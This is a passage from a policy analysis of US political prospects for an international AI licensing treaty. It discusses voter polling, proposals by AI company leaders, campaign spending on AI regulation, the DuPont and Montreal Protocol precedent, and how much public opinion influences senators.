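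Republican voters do not seem to mind licences as such. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked them how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41 per cent wanted the government to approve systems before release, and 9 per cent chose neither. The question offered no lighter form of regulation, which probably inflated the first two figures. But Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll that also found 73 per cent support for approval by a government board, with no gap between the parties. In both polls, American authorities would have the power to refuse approval.

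Opinion is more divided when a question mentions China or the American lead. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that the same people were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority wanted stricter rules despite that risk. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats think it extremely or very important that the United States leads in AI. A treaty that held China to the same limits might avoid much of this trade-off, but these pollsters did not ask about one.

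### Polls that mention other countries

Three polls come closer to the subject. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey that asked about a weapons treaty. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a poll on coordinating rules with other countries. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers coordination with allies.

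| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Overall result | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour | 75% | 77% |
| Fox News | Voters, May 2026 | Coordinating AI rules with other countries, rather than acting independently | 51% to 49% | About 40% | About 60% |
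| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 55% to 26% | 49% | 55% |

Only the Maryland researchers asked about a treaty and about enforcement. They first gave respondents arguments for and against, and most found the opposing arguments convincing too, including the warning that restraint could help America's enemies. Their result is the most encouraging for treaty supporters, but it concerns weapons that fire without human control. A ban on those weapons would not stop an American company from training its next commercial model.

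The other two polls covered much weaker commitments and found less support. Of the fifteen measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party, coordination with allies was the least popular among both Democrats and Republicans. By contrast, 86 per cent of the institute's respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the question did not specify who would control it.

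Guerreschi, who leads a coalition for an AI treaty, writes that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong treaty, but he names no poll, date or question. No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether an international body should be able to stop an American company's project over the US government's objections.

### Who would enforce an agreement, and at what cost

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a survey experiment to test which features of an agreement people care about. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

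Across the seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points and international to national rules by about three. Americans strongly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary who would enforce the rules or what they would cost. Their results suggest that the word "international" neither attracts nor repels most Americans, but they don't show how Americans would react to a foreign veto.

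A RAND survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025 asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. People more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms. The question was also about running AI systems rather than licensing them, so the survey is weak evidence of public support for an international regulator.

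In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) surveyed more than 8,500 people in the United States, France, Germany and Britain about climate agreements. Support fell as the cost rose, and was higher when more countries took part and when countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty. Americans may therefore accept some enforcement if it applies to everyone and costs them little. But a penalty for a government is easier to accept than a foreign order to an American company.

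Which other countries joined the treaty would matter too. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The finding does not show how many of them would change their minds if inspectors could visit Chinese data centres.

### What the companies have asked for

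Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing incident information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

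Governments could do all of this without giving an international body any say over a particular training run. American officials could apply the common standards to American companies and keep the final decision. A senator who opposed the licensing treaty could support what Altman and Amodei asked for without contradiction.

OpenAI went further in May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that AI projects above some threshold of capability or computation would eventually need an international authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. But in May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that having to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous. Senators have reason to wonder how long his support for any particular rule would last.

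Anthropic and OpenAI both made new proposals on 30 November 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" that Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Neither company asked for an international licensing body. A voluntary delay shows that a company can slow down, but it doesn't restrain a competitor that refuses to.

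Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects much of the case for restraint. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that the safe way to develop it was in the open. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a computing threshold, because companies limited to training smaller models would need fewer chips.

### Money in the 2026 elections

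AI companies and investors funded campaigns both for and against AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wanted one national framework instead of differing state laws, and it opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and controls on chip exports.

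Neither group made a treaty part of its programme, so their spending is poor evidence of how donors would react to one. It does show that a senator who voted for a licensing treaty could face a well-funded opponent in the next primary. The gun owners who opposed the Arms Trade Treaty had votes as well as money, but $125 million is still enough to pay for a large advertising campaign.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

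The Senate voted 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988 to consent to the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The vote is the best example for the view that a treaty will pass once industry supports it.

The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and had resisted controls for years. In 1986 an American industry group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon endorsed limits too. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 while European companies kept making them, and an environmental group was suing to force more American rules. A treaty would at least restrict DuPont's competitors too. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, and some Europeans suspected this was its real motive.

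When the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty, DuPont, the most important producer of CFCs, accepted it but did not want it tightened much. Ten days before the vote, DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The company did not announce that it would stop making them until ten days after the vote, when a scientific panel had reported new evidence of ozone loss.

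A unanimous vote cannot show how much DuPont's position mattered, particularly since President Reagan, a Republican, also supported the treaty. Later cases are better evidence. Industry also backed the Kigali Amendment, which 27 Republicans voted against, and the Law of the Sea Convention, which 34 Republicans refused to support. Industry support removes one source of opposition, but it does not win over senators who object for other reasons.

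AI companies would also find a treaty harder to accept than DuPont did. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the models that a licensing treaty would restrict. DuPont changed its position because it faced the prospect of strict American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. If Congress passed a licensing law first, American developers might likewise ask for a treaty that bound Chinese ones. That is another reason for supporters to seek the domestic law before the treaty.

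### When public majorities move senators

About four in five Americans supported the nuclear test ban treaty in June 1999 polling, but the Senate rejected it that October. Roughly seven in ten supported joining the International Criminal Court in 2002, the year the Bush administration renounced Clinton's signature on the court's treaty.

These cases fit the findings of *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page 2005), which compared the foreign policy views of American officials with those of several other groups over almost three decades. Business leaders with international interests appeared to have the most influence, followed by experts. The general public had much less, except under particular conditions. Such comparisons cannot fully show who persuaded whom, but they suggest that senators can usually ignore a majority that is not paying attention.

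A small group that cares intensely can have more effect than a larger group that cares less, as homeschoolers did in opposing the disability convention. More people may come to base their votes on AI, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected its political importance to grow. But a Republican senator has to worry first about Republican primary voters, and in the Fox News poll about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI rules.

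Voters' view of a treaty can depend on which president submits it. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that hawkish presidents can win support for arms control with fewer concessions than dovish ones, who have to make concessions to sceptics in return for their endorsements. Obama's spending promises during the New START debate fit that argument. Trump might be able to win Republican support for an agreement with China without making such large concessions.

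### Why company support could backfire

If business leaders influence foreign policy more than voters do, Altman and Amodei ought to be valuable allies for a treaty. But their support might also lose it Republican votes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect a company from competition. Some Republicans in Congress dismiss the companies' warnings for similar reasons.

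The suspicion has some basis. A limit on new training runs would help the companies that already have the best models, and a large developer can afford lawyers and safety reviews more easily than a new one. This gives a senator who dislikes the treaty a defensible reason to discount the companies' warnings, though the warnings could still be true.

Voters also distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Among the Republicans whom ARI surveyed, 82 per cent agreed that large technology companies should not police themselves. This distrust strengthens the case for outside control of AI companies, but it also makes their executives poor advocates for it. Republican senators would probably find a treaty more credible if a company that stood to lose sales supported it. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but its chief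 executive, Jensen Huang, has given no sign that he would support one.
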